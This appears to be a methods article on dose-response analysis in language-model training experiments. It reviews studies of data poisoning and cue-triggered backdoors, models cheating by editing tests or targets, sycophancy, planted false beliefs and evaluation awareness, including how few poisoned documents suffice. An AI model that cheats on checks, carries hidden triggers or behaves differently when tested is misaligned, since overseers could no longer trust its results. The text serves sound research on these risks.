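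A monotone relationship also does little to rule out an alternative cause that grows with the dose. Suppose an experimenter replaces 10%, 20% and 40% of a dataset with flattering examples. If the model flatters more often as the share rises, the cause may be the flattering examples or the loss of the ordinary examples they replaced. Both explanations predict a monotone curve, as in Rothman and Weiss's objection, so adding a fourth or fifth mixture fraction wouldn't distinguish them. A control that replaces the same share of the data with neutral examples would distinguish them.

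### Could the order be chance?

If the signal has no effect and each arm has one run, every ordering of the arms by behaviour rate is equally likely, provided that chance variation is the same in each arm and there are no ties. With $k$ arms there are $k!$ orderings, and in only one of them does the rate rise with every increase in signal strength. The probability of a perfect rise by chance is therefore 1/6 for three arms, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. These probabilities double if the experimenter would have found a perfect fall just as interesting.

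A rising line through three points is weak evidence, because three values will rise in order one time in six even if the training has no effect. Measuring many behaviours weakens the evidence further. If an experimenter measures 20 independent behaviours in four arms and the training affects none of them, the probability that at least one rises at every step is $1-(23/24)^{20}$, or 57%.

Order is also an unreliable sign of a real effect. If each increase in dose raises the true average rate by one between-run standard deviation, an experiment with three arms and one run in each will put the measured rates in the right order only 54% of the time. Requiring a perfect rise would therefore miss the effect in almost half of such experiments.

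A trend test uses the sizes of the rates as well as their order, and it can include several runs per arm. The simplest kind needs few assumptions. Take these invented results from six runs:

| Dose | One run | Another run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| 2 | 12% | 21% | 16.5% |

Multiplying each run's rate by its dose and adding the results gives 88. If the dose had no effect, the same six rates could have occurred in any arrangement across the arms. There are 90 ways to divide six runs among three arms of two, and 6 of them give a total of 88 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 6/90, or 0.067. Treating the sampled answers as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

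More runs per arm average out chance variation and increase the number of possible arrangements, which lowers the smallest p-value the test can give. With three arms and one run in each, that minimum is 1/6, so the test can't reach conventional significance however large the effect. With two runs per arm it is 1/90, and with three it is 1/1,680, or about 0.0006.

The experimenter has to choose the test to match how they assigned the doses, not to get a smaller p-value. Suppose each column of the table came from its own starting checkpoint, which the experimenter copied three times, training one copy at each dose. Models in the right-hand column show more of the behaviour at every dose, and the first test treats that difference between checkpoints as noise. A test that matches this design shuffles the doses only within each column. This gives $6\times6=36$ arrangements, and only the observed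 one reaches 88, because both columns already rise with every increase in dose. The p-value is 1/36, or 0.028, which is smaller than the first test's.

Other trend tests work on the same principle. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares every pair of runs from different arms and counts how often the run with the higher dose has the higher rate. A regression of each run's log-odds on its dose also estimates the slope, but it assumes a particular shape for the curve. None of these tests shows that the curve is monotone. Rates of 5%, 25% and 20% rise overall and could easily pass a trend test, even though the rate falls at the last step. Showing that every increase in dose raises the rate requires comparing neighbouring arms, and those differences are smaller and take more runs to detect.

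### Where to place the doses

Advice about doses seems to conflict. Hill's argument favours many levels, while statisticians who design clinical trials often recommend two treatments that are as different as possible. Rosenbaum (2004) compared the options by their design sensitivity, the size of hidden bias that could explain away a real effect in a very large sample. Higher values are better. In one of his comparisons, each treated subject has five controls and two unrelated outcomes, and a dose of 1 raises each outcome by half a standard deviation:

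| Doses given to treated subjects | Design sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 3.75 |
| 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a third of subjects each | 4.56 |
| 1.5 for everyone | 7.48 |

Varying the dose is better than giving everyone the average dose, and giving everyone the highest dose is much better still. If the doses already vary, the analysis should use them, since ignoring them lowers the design sensitivity from 4.56 to 3.66. These figures assume an effect proportional to the dose, so the highest dose always has the largest effect.

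Hidden bias in who receives which dose is not the main worry in a training experiment, but a similar trade-off applies to precision. If the response is a straight line and runs vary with standard deviation $s$, the estimated slope has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the dose of run $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average dose. Twelve runs split between doses of 0 and 1 make the sum 3. The same twelve runs spread evenly over 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 make it 1.67, and the standard error of the slope is 34% larger. Putting four runs at each end and two at each middle dose is a compromise, with a standard error 19% larger than in the two-arm design. The experimenter gives up some precision in exchange for a chance to see whether the response really is a straight line.

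The straight-line assumption is doubtful for a behaviour rate, so the range of doses matters as much as their spacing. In the earlier example of a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, the settled rate passes 50% at a bonus of about 0.69. An experimenter who tried bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would see rates of 2% or less even if training followed the theory exactly, and might conclude that the reward had no effect. Doses all far above 0.69 would give a flat line near 100%. An experimenter can find the steep part of the curve by measuring the starting rate and training one or two pilot runs, but the pilot runs should not count in the final test, because they influenced the choice of doses.

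### Predictions made before training

Researchers can make a dose-response gradient more informative by writing down what they expect before training. Recording the expected direction justifies a one-sided test. Recording the prompts, doses and test prevents them from trying several and reporting the one that rises. They can also predict a quantity, which is much easier to get wrong than a direction.

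Lyu and colleagues measured the initial strength of the signal for the loopholes in their judges, before training could affect it. They reasoned that training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They took both rates from the starting model and the judge, multiplied them, and called the result the answer pattern's exposure. If a model writes a lone bracket in 2.5% of its answers and the judge accepts brackets 69% of the time, the bracket should receive about 4.4 rewards in each training step of 256 answers.

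The untrained model almost never wrote such answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of 14 worthless patterns. They recorded every exposure score before the reinforcement learning began. In all 12 main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure score. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only 6 of these runs, and how often the model wrote each pattern predicted it in only 2.

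Across the 12 first exploits, the training step at which the exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to spread. Lyu and colleagues used this relationship to predict winners and time windows for ten further runs. In six of these, they put only two patterns into the fine-tuning data, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was weaker in either frequency or acceptance. The predicted pattern won within the window in all six runs, although it took hold after only 62 to 73% of the predicted number of steps. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and three of the predictions were right.

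A separate experiment tested the effect of dose. It divided the 14 patterns at random into groups of five, five and four, and assigned each group a different dose, so that each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. The doses rotated across three seeds so that every pattern received every dose once. With four judges and two levels of difficulty, this made 24 runs, and each dose applied to 112 combinations of run and pattern. The model learned to exploit the pattern in none of the 112 combinations at the lowest dose, 2 at the middle dose and 7 at the highest.

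Lyu and colleagues ranked the doses 1, 2 and 3 and added up the ranks of the nine exploited patterns, which gave 25. They compared this with the totals from all 252,252 ways of dividing the patterns into the three groups. The average total was 18.1, and the two-sided p-value for 25 was 0.056. The one-sided value was 0.033, which would be appropriate if they had committed to the direction beforehand. They describe recording the exposure scores and the predicted winners before training, but not the dose hypothesis.

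The p-value is not much smaller, despite the contrast of seven exploits against none, because all nine exploits involved just four patterns, and a single random division determined which doses those patterns received in every run. With these four patterns, even the most favourable division would have given a total of 26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.017. If the nine exploits had been independent, each equally likely to occur at any dose, the chance of a total of 25 or more would have been about 0.003. More judges or more sampled answers might not have lowered the p-value. A new random division for each seed could have allowed smaller p-values, though some patterns might then never have received the highest dose.

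The control runs support the same conclusion as the gradient. Three runs started from a model whose fine-tuning data contained none of the patterns. None of these runs learned to exploit the judge, while all three matching runs with the patterns did. This comparison and the successful predictions are at least as persuasive as the dose test in showing that more examples of a pattern make its later exploitation more likely. Competition between patterns makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Once one pattern takes over a run, it crowds out the others, so raising the dose of one pattern can lower the rate of another whose dose has not changed.

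## Data mixtures: the number of examples or their share

Suppose a training set contains 100 examples of cheating and 1,900 honest examples, so the mixture fraction is 5%. An experimenter can raise the fraction to 10% by swapping 100 honest examples for cheating ones, adding 111 cheating examples, or deleting 1,000 honest ones. All three changes give the same dose on a plot against mixture fraction, but the model sees 200, 211 or 100 examples of cheating, respectively.

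Three doses are easy to confuse here: the number of distinct examples that carry the signal (the count), their share of the data, and the number of times training passes over each one. With $S$ signal examples and $C$ others, the share is

$$f=\frac{S}{S+C}$$

Fixing any two of $S$, $C$ and $f$ fixes the third, so the share cannot change unless at least one of the counts does. Adding ordinary data will not weaken the behaviour if only the count matters, and doubling both $S$ and $C$ will have no effect if only the share matters. The number of passes can vary independently of both the count and the share. For example, 500 examples seen once and 100 examples seen five times each both give 500 exposures.

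A simple model of supervised fine-tuning suggests when each dose would matter. Suppose the signal examples and the others answer the same kind of prompt, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the behaviour. If $p$ is the current behaviour rate, the data push the log-odds in proportion to

$$S(1-p)-Cp$$

While the behaviour is rare, the push is close to $S$ because the other examples barely reduce it. They reduce it more as $p$ grows, and the push reaches zero at $p=S/(S+C)$, where the model shows the behaviour as often as its training data do. In this mathematical model, the initial speed therefore depends on the number of examples that show the behaviour, while the final rate depends on their share of the data.

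Suppose every signal example contains a cue, such as a particular phrase, that no other example contains. The other examples then have no effect on prompts with the cue. The push on those prompts is $S(1-p)$, so the rate approaches 100% whatever the share of signal examples, and how close it gets depends on the number of exposures. Real models use the same parameters for prompts with and without the cue, so the other examples always have some effect on prompts with it.

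### Verb forms in BERT

An early experiment on grammar varied count and share separately. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and tested whether it chose the verb form that agreed with the subject. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then put back chosen numbers of those sentences. This changed the total amount of text by less than 1%.

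When the singular and plural of each verb were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of occurrences of each form rose from 1 to 10,000. The count therefore mattered even when the share stayed at half. When one form was held at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and the other varied from 1 to 10,000, errors on the fixed form rose as the other became more common, even though the fixed form's own count did not change.

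A form's share of its own verb's occurrences mattered here, while its share of all the text was tiny in every arm. Small classifiers trained on BERT's internal states suggested two sources of error. For rare verbs, the internal states often did not encode whether a form was singular or plural. When the rival form was much more common, that information was usually present, but BERT still predicted the more common form.

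### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied cheating on a number puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, disabling the test or changing the target. A pass without a correct solution counts as cheating, and a program can detect this exactly.

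For demonstrations, Khalifa and colleagues used solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, of which about 187 (1.2%) were cheats. They fine-tuned models on all 15,599 for five passes, then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded passing the test and using the right format. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. When they removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated. This zero-dose control is good evidence that the cheating demonstrations caused the cheating in that model.

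Other models resisted. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether resistant models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues built three datasets of 2,000 examples, with 5%, 10% and 20% cheats. They fine-tuned three small models on each dataset before the same kind of reinforcement learning. The final rates of cheating were approximately:

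| Model | 5% cheats | 10% and 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, the rapid rise in cheating began later in the 5% arm than in the other two. The growth law for a plain gradient predicts such a delay. If fine-tuning left the models cheating 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, they would reach 50% after about 25, 13 and 6.5 units of time. The law also predicts that the arms eventually converge, as they did for Llama. For the two Qwen models, a gap between the arms remained when the runs ended.

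Khalifa and colleagues kept dataset size and the length of fine-tuning the same in every arm, which rules out both as causes. They conclude that the design isolates the share of cheats as the cause, but the number of cheats also quadrupled, from 100 to 200 to 400, while the number of honest examples fell by only 16%, from 1,900 to 1,600. A model that responded only to the number of cheats could therefore have produced the same curves.

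Two experiments by Khalifa and colleagues give better evidence against the idea that only the number of cheats matters. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 187 cheats among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The extra honest demonstrations in the larger dataset may have competed with the cheats, or they may have improved the model's arithmetic and made cheating less necessary. However, the two experiments also differed in the amount of fine-tuning, and Khalifa and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across seeds.

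The small-model sweep lacks a zero-dose arm, which is a serious gap for Qwen2.5-3B. Without fine-tuning on demonstrations, that model learned during reinforcement learning to cheat about 60% of the time by changing the target number, which is more often than in any of its three arms. A control with 2,000 honest examples would show whether adding 100 cheats raised the model's final cheating rate.

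Khalifa and colleagues also varied the reward, starting from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 that a cheat would otherwise earn. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. Even at the largest penalty, a cheat still earned more than a failed attempt, so making cheats earn less than honest solutions seems to have been enough. As the penalty grew, cheating on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training data, fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

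### Evidence that the count matters

In the largest experiment on this question, the number of examples predicted the behaviour better than their share of the training data did. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text, designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach the behaviour, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

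If only the share mattered, and model size made no difference, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest, or at least 2,000. The experiment clearly contradicts that. It gives weaker evidence that the required number is constant, because any number between 100 and 250 fits the results at each size. Dilution could therefore have more than doubled the requirement without changing which arms succeeded.

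The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more ordinary text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size could have offset the dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and double the usual amount of text, and found similar results. These runs held model size fixed but covered only a fourfold range of ordinary text. In another test, they resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a cue. The share of signal examples varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of signal examples the model had seen.

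In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of signal examples and the number of ordinary examples separately in a grid of 161 fine-tuning runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to show a hidden behaviour only when the prompt contained a particular cue. The signal count ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the ordinary count from 795 to 3,181. They ran four seeds for each combination where the outcome was uncertain. They counted the behaviour as learned if it appeared in responses to at least 90% of prompts with the cue.

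No run with fewer than 750 signal examples learned the behaviour, even when these examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by share, the success rate dipped from 22 of 48 runs at shares of 25–35% to 6 of 17 at 35–45%. They treat the dip as evidence against the share as the explanation for success, but a difference of this size could easily be chance, and success otherwise mostly rose with the share. The failures at high shares and low counts are more convincing evidence.

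Chance had a large effect near the boundary. With 2,000 signal examples and 2,386 others, four seeds gave rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. Every arm of the grid made two passes over its data, so arms with more ordinary data trained for more steps. If ordinary data dilute the signal but longer training strengthens it, the two effects could partly cancel.

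Pallakonda and colleagues also measured how often the behaviour appeared without its cue. Of the 63 runs that had learned the behaviour, 36 had no more signal examples than ordinary ones. In 31 of those 36, the behaviour appeared in at most 2% of prompts without the cue. The same was true of only 7 of the other 27 runs, where signal examples outnumbered ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the balance between the two kinds of data keeps the behaviour tied to its cue.

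Their results fit an explanation based on the number of ordinary examples at least as well. With 1,988 or more ordinary examples, 34 of 35 runs stayed within the 2% limit, compared with 4 of 28 runs with fewer. This cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so its better fit is only suggestive. But the explanation matches the simple model with a cue, in which examples with the cue teach the model when to show the behaviour and examples without it teach the model when not to. How well the model learns each lesson would then depend mainly on how many examples teach that lesson.

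### Evidence for dilution

The Hubble models, by contrast, show a clear effect of additional ordinary data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each added text a number of copies, such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, so texts with many copies were on average not inherently easier to learn than texts with few, unlike the naturally duplicated passages that Carlini and colleagues studied.

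Memorisation rose with the number of copies, but on nearly all tests it rose more slowly in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on a fifth as much text. Both models were the same size, unlike those in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, so size can't explain the difference. However, each combination had only one run. The thousands of added texts give precise estimates for each model, but they can't show how much another run would differ.

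Further runs suggest forgetting contributes to dilution. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with the added texts confined to part of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. In a longer run with the same number of copies, more ordinary text separates the copies, so the model has more time to forget.

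### Distinct examples and repeated passes

Both of these pretraining experiments gave the models more exposures by adding documents or copies. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a separate question, whether distinct examples work better than repetition. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F.

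The model typically began to answer in line with the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 invented documents. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, benefited from more documents. The standard recipe adds one ordinary web document for every invented one. If the smaller sets also followed this recipe, invented documents stayed at half of the data as their number rose from 500 to 40,000, so their share can't explain why the model agreed with the claim more often. But the runs with more documents also had more training steps, which could be part of the explanation.

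Slocum and colleagues then held the number of training steps fixed by repeating the smaller document sets, so that a set of 2,000 documents got 20 passes and a set of 40,000 got one. For the more plausible claims, much smaller sets worked about as well as the full set, so the number of exposures seems to have mattered more than the number of distinct documents. Repetition worked less well for the least plausible claims. Agreement with one such claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once.

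The variety of the documents also mattered on some tests. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked models about the claim directly, but it made models much better at applying the claim to related problems. Raising the dose by copying the same few examples may therefore produce the full effect on direct questions but a weaker one elsewhere.

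### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which data compete with the signal. Ordinary web text almost never contains Souly and colleagues' cue phrase, so it offers almost no examples of normal writing after that phrase. In Countdown-Code, the honest and cheating demonstrations answer the same kind of prompt. The simple model therefore predicts that adding ordinary data matters much more in Countdown-Code.

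Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. The examples that competed most directly with these signal examples were harmful requests without the cue, followed by refusals, and the dataset always contained equal numbers of the two. The experiment varied the number of signal examples and the amount of unrelated, harmless data. For a given number of signal examples, the amount of unrelated data had little effect. This supports the view that the number of signal examples matters more than their share of the whole dataset, but the experiment didn't vary the ratio of signal examples to refusals.

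*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and an equal number of harmless examples. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations left the model's hacking score essentially unchanged. Replacing the same 151 with good-faith answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points, from 63.5 on a 100-point scale. Both changes left 454 demonstrations, which made up similar shares of the dataset: 43% after deletion and 38% after replacement. The large difference in effect therefore seems to come from the competing good-faith answers.

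Competing answers can't explain the whole difference, because the other text in the Hubble corpus doesn't contradict an inserted biography. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the experiments measured different behaviours. To recite a biography, a model has to retain details that appear nowhere else, while every special document in the gibberish experiment taught the same short rule. Souly and colleagues also measured success by the increase in perplexity, or how much less predictable the text became, after the cue. An increase of 50 counted as success, and all the successful models exceeded 200, so a moderate loss of strength from dilution would not have changed which models passed.

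Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models needed a higher share because they were much smaller than those of Souly and colleagues. But the smallest model in the pretraining experiment had 600 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the small models in Countdown-Code, and 250 documents were enough for it. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble models did memorise texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones, so an increase in model size could hide the effect of dilution when model size and dilution increase together.

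The experiments also differ in the stage of training they measure. Countdown-Code reports cheating after reinforcement learning, which can turn a small difference left by fine-tuning into a large one, while the pretraining experiments measure the direct effect of the text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits curves relating the amount of corrupted text in pretraining to its effect, and finds that their slopes change during a run and with model size. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a behaviour that the model had learned completely.

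Adding ordinary data can strengthen a training signal. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer "Michael" in German without changing their responses to control prompts. One small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never learned this from 15,000 signal examples alone, but in a single run with 2,500 signal examples and 97,500 ordinary ones, it showed the behaviour up to 92% of the time. With only 500 signal examples, however, adding ordinary data lowered the rate as the average number of signal examples per batch fell below one. Neither the number of signal examples nor their share predicts both results on its own.

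### A grid that separates count from share

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary $S$ and $C$ independently. A small grid could start from the 5% arm of Countdown-Code and double each count twice. The cells give the resulting share of cheats:

| Cheating examples | 1,900 honest | 3,800 honest | 7,600 honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
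| 400 | 17.4% | 9.5% | 5.0% |

If only the count matters, the behaviour rate will be constant along each row. If only the share matters, it will be the same in the three cells at 5%, even though the number of cheats quadruples. A regression can also detect anything in between:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\ln S+c\ln C$$

If only the count matters, $c=0$, and if only the share matters, $c=-b$, because the share depends only on the ratio of $S$ to $C$. In the original sweep, every increase in $S$ came with a fixed decrease in $C$, so no analysis could have estimated $b$ and $c$ separately.

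Training length matters because the arms range from 2,000 to 8,000 examples. The number of times the model sees cheating depends on the count of cheating examples if the number of passes is fixed, and on their share if the number of steps is fixed, so either choice builds one of the rival explanations into the design. The experimenter can avoid this by adding neutral examples from an unrelated task until every arm has 8,000, then training every arm for the same number of steps. The shares in the table would then be shares of the puzzle examples only, much as the BERT experiment compared forms of the same verb. A few extra arms without the neutral examples would show whether those examples affect the results.

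Each column also needs a zero-dose control with only honest examples, which stays out of the regression because $\ln 0$ is undefined. Three seeds per arm would make 27 runs for the grid and nine for the controls. If that is too many runs, the four corner cells alone still separate count from share, and the runs saved can go to more seeds. Another arm could replace 400 distinct cheats with 100 cheats that each appear four times, to separate the number of distinct examples from the number of exposures. An experiment like Countdown-Code should measure the cheating rate both before and after reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning may change the shape of the dose-response curve.

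## Training steps as a dose

Training steps are the dose that takes the least compute to vary. An experimenter can save checkpoints at 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 steps during one 1,000-step run, whereas separate runs of those lengths would take 3,000 steps in total. The resulting curve is also the hardest to interpret, because a later checkpoint has had more of everything in the training recipe, not just more of the signal under study.

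### What else changes between checkpoints

If a run rewards both politeness and flattery, a rise in flattery between two checkpoints could come from the flattery reward or spill over from the politeness reward. The order of the data can also affect the comparison, since a model can forget data from early in training, as the Hubble models did. If a run leaves its hardest prompts until last, late checkpoints differ from early ones in both how long they have trained and which prompts they trained on most recently.

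The learning rate usually changes as well. Many recipes lower it from a peak to zero along half a cosine wave. Under Adam, the size of each update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates so far is a better guide than the step count to how far the parameters can have moved. After a fraction $u$ of the run, the share of the total sum is

$$u+\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi}$$

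The first half of the steps therefore supplies 82% of the total, and the last quarter only 2.5%. The behaviour rate may level off near the end of such a run simply because the updates have become tiny.

For the same reason, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the end of a short one. At step 500 of a 1,000-step run, the learning rates add up to 64% more than in a complete 500-step run with the same peak, but the model hasn't had the final stretch of small updates. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which has AI agents train other models, the final decay alone added 6.8 points to one model's score on a development test. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on optimisers, gives the same warning about its own intermediate checkpoints, but notes that two arms with the same schedule are still comparable at each checkpoint.

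### Checkpoints, separate runs and paired runs

The checkpoints of one run show when a behaviour changed. If the behaviour was rare at the start and common at the end, the change happened in this stage of training rather than an earlier one. But fifty checkpoints still count as only one run, because each starts from the parameters of the one before. Suppose training has no systematic effect on a behaviour and its rate drifts, equally likely to rise or fall between checkpoints. The rate would then rise at every step across five checkpoints one time in 16, compared with one time in 120 for five independent runs. To learn whether a rise is repeatable, the experimenter has to train several seeds, fit a trend to each and compare the trends.

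An experimenter can instead train separate runs that end at different steps, each with its own complete schedule. The results are then independent, and every point on the curve is a finished model of the kind a developer might release. This design can show that longer training under a given recipe raises the behaviour rate, but not which part of the recipe is responsible, because all the rewards still increase together.

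Blank and colleagues measured a dose-response curve by training models on random subsets of the OLMo preference data. Sycophancy rose with the number of examples, and it took at least 75,000 to match the released DPO model. The curve resembled the models' learning curve on the preference task itself. They infer that sycophancy is a feature of the training method rather than a side effect. The resemblance fits that view, but anything else that develops gradually as the model learns the task could follow a similar curve.

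To isolate the effect of a suspected reward, the experimenter can train two copies of the model from the same starting point, with the same prompts, schedule and number of steps, and leave that reward out of one. If flattery goes from 5% to 30% with the reward and from 5% to 22% without it, the reward accounts for only 8 points of the 25-point rise, which couldn't be seen from the first run alone. Saving checkpoints in both runs also shows when the gap opens. One pair of runs isn't enough, because the two soon sample different answers even if they start from the same seed. Under GRPO's usual normalisation, removing one reward also strengthens the others, so the experimenter must check that the remaining signal is comparable.

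*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained 40 models for 1,000 GRPO steps each, 20 with a particular value (such as mentorship) emphasised and 20 with one suppressed, plus a neutral baseline. Sycophancy in the two groups diverged during training. On a scale from 0 to 6, the neutral model ended at 2.61, with 19 of the 20 emphasised models above it and all 20 suppressed models below it. Few runs are convincing individually, since 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlap the baseline's, but the two groups separate far too cleanly for chance. The comparison with neutral training is weaker because it relies on one neutral run, and another seed might have ended somewhat higher or lower.

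A control run in which the behaviour stays flat also helps identify the cause of a rise. *FaithRL* (2026) rewarded individual reasoning steps for being faithful, meaning supported by the evidence, and the share of faithful steps rose throughout training. With standard GRPO, the share didn't rise meaningfully. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that rewarding only the final answer can improve accuracy without making the written reasoning matter more to that answer. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't produce faithful reasoning by itself, so the rise in *FaithRL* is much more likely to come from the extra reward than from longer training.

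### Sycophancy over reinforcement learning

The best-known curves of sycophancy over training steps come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which tracked several kinds of sycophancy through the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, Anthropic's chat model at the time. The paper measured feedback sycophancy by how much the model's comments on an argument changed when users said they liked or disliked it. For mimicry, users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the paper measured how often the model repeated the mistake without correcting it. Both increased over the run.

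In the 52-billion-parameter assistant, by contrast, mimicry showed no clear trend. The two assistants trained against different preference models, and the curves come from one run of each, so they are not enough to explain why mimicry rose in only one assistant.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the paper infers that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. It also argues that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly penalised it. This rules out a strong penalty in the preference model, but the observed rise could still come from something other than a direct reward for agreement.

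An experiment without training gives clearer evidence about the preference model. The researchers applied best-of-$N$ sampling to an earlier Claude model, using the Claude 2 preference model to select from up to 32 replies. They then repeated the selection after adding an exchange to the start of the conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers. The same preference model then consistently selected less sycophantic replies. Only the scoring differed, so the original scores must have favoured sycophancy more than the modified ones did. Yet selection with the original scores reduced mimicry as $N$ grew, whereas training Claude 2 against the same preference model had increased it. The direction of a curve can evidently depend on the starting model and the method of optimisation.

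### Sycophancy across training stages

Researchers can use open models to study stages of training before reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported on 13 checkpoints from the OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question.

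The model's initial lead was measured as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which a claim for the suggested answer reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. After further training, its lead is 4 and the same claim pushes it by 2, so it keeps its answer even though the claim affects it more.

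Something similar happened in the real models. Training after the base stage multiplied the top option's typical lead over the second-ranked option by between 2 and 20, so many models switched less often even though claims pushed them at least as hard. From a curve of switching rates alone, training would have appeared to make them more resistant to suggestion. The ranking of sources hardly changed. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of claims, such as one from a professor and one from an unreliable stranger, and found that the same claim had the stronger push in both the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 comparisons.

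The results were different in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did, even when the two had held the answer equally firmly. If the user's reply named a wrong alternative, trained models adopted it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same words came before the question. Tülu 3 gave in to a plain objection most often after supervised fine-tuning, and less often after DPO. OLMo-2 gave in more often after each stage.

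In these results, giving in to an objection mostly appears later in training than deference to a claim in the prompt. The results cover only single-letter answers and one round of objection. A sequence of training stages also isn't a proper dose, because much more than the number of steps changes between stages.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that preference training is not mainly responsible for sycophancy. On mathematical and medical questions, the preference stage lowered sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by only 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. The big increase in SmolLM3, from 24.5% to 53.4%, came with supervised fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues, using a test based on objections to correct answers, had found a much larger rise in OLMo-3-7B at the preference stage. The difference between the tests probably explains part of this disagreement, so a claim about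 the stage at which sycophancy appears needs to specify the kind of sycophancy.

### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness if it recognises, or says, that someone is testing it. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this became more common as OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3. They studied a period of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples on alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks.

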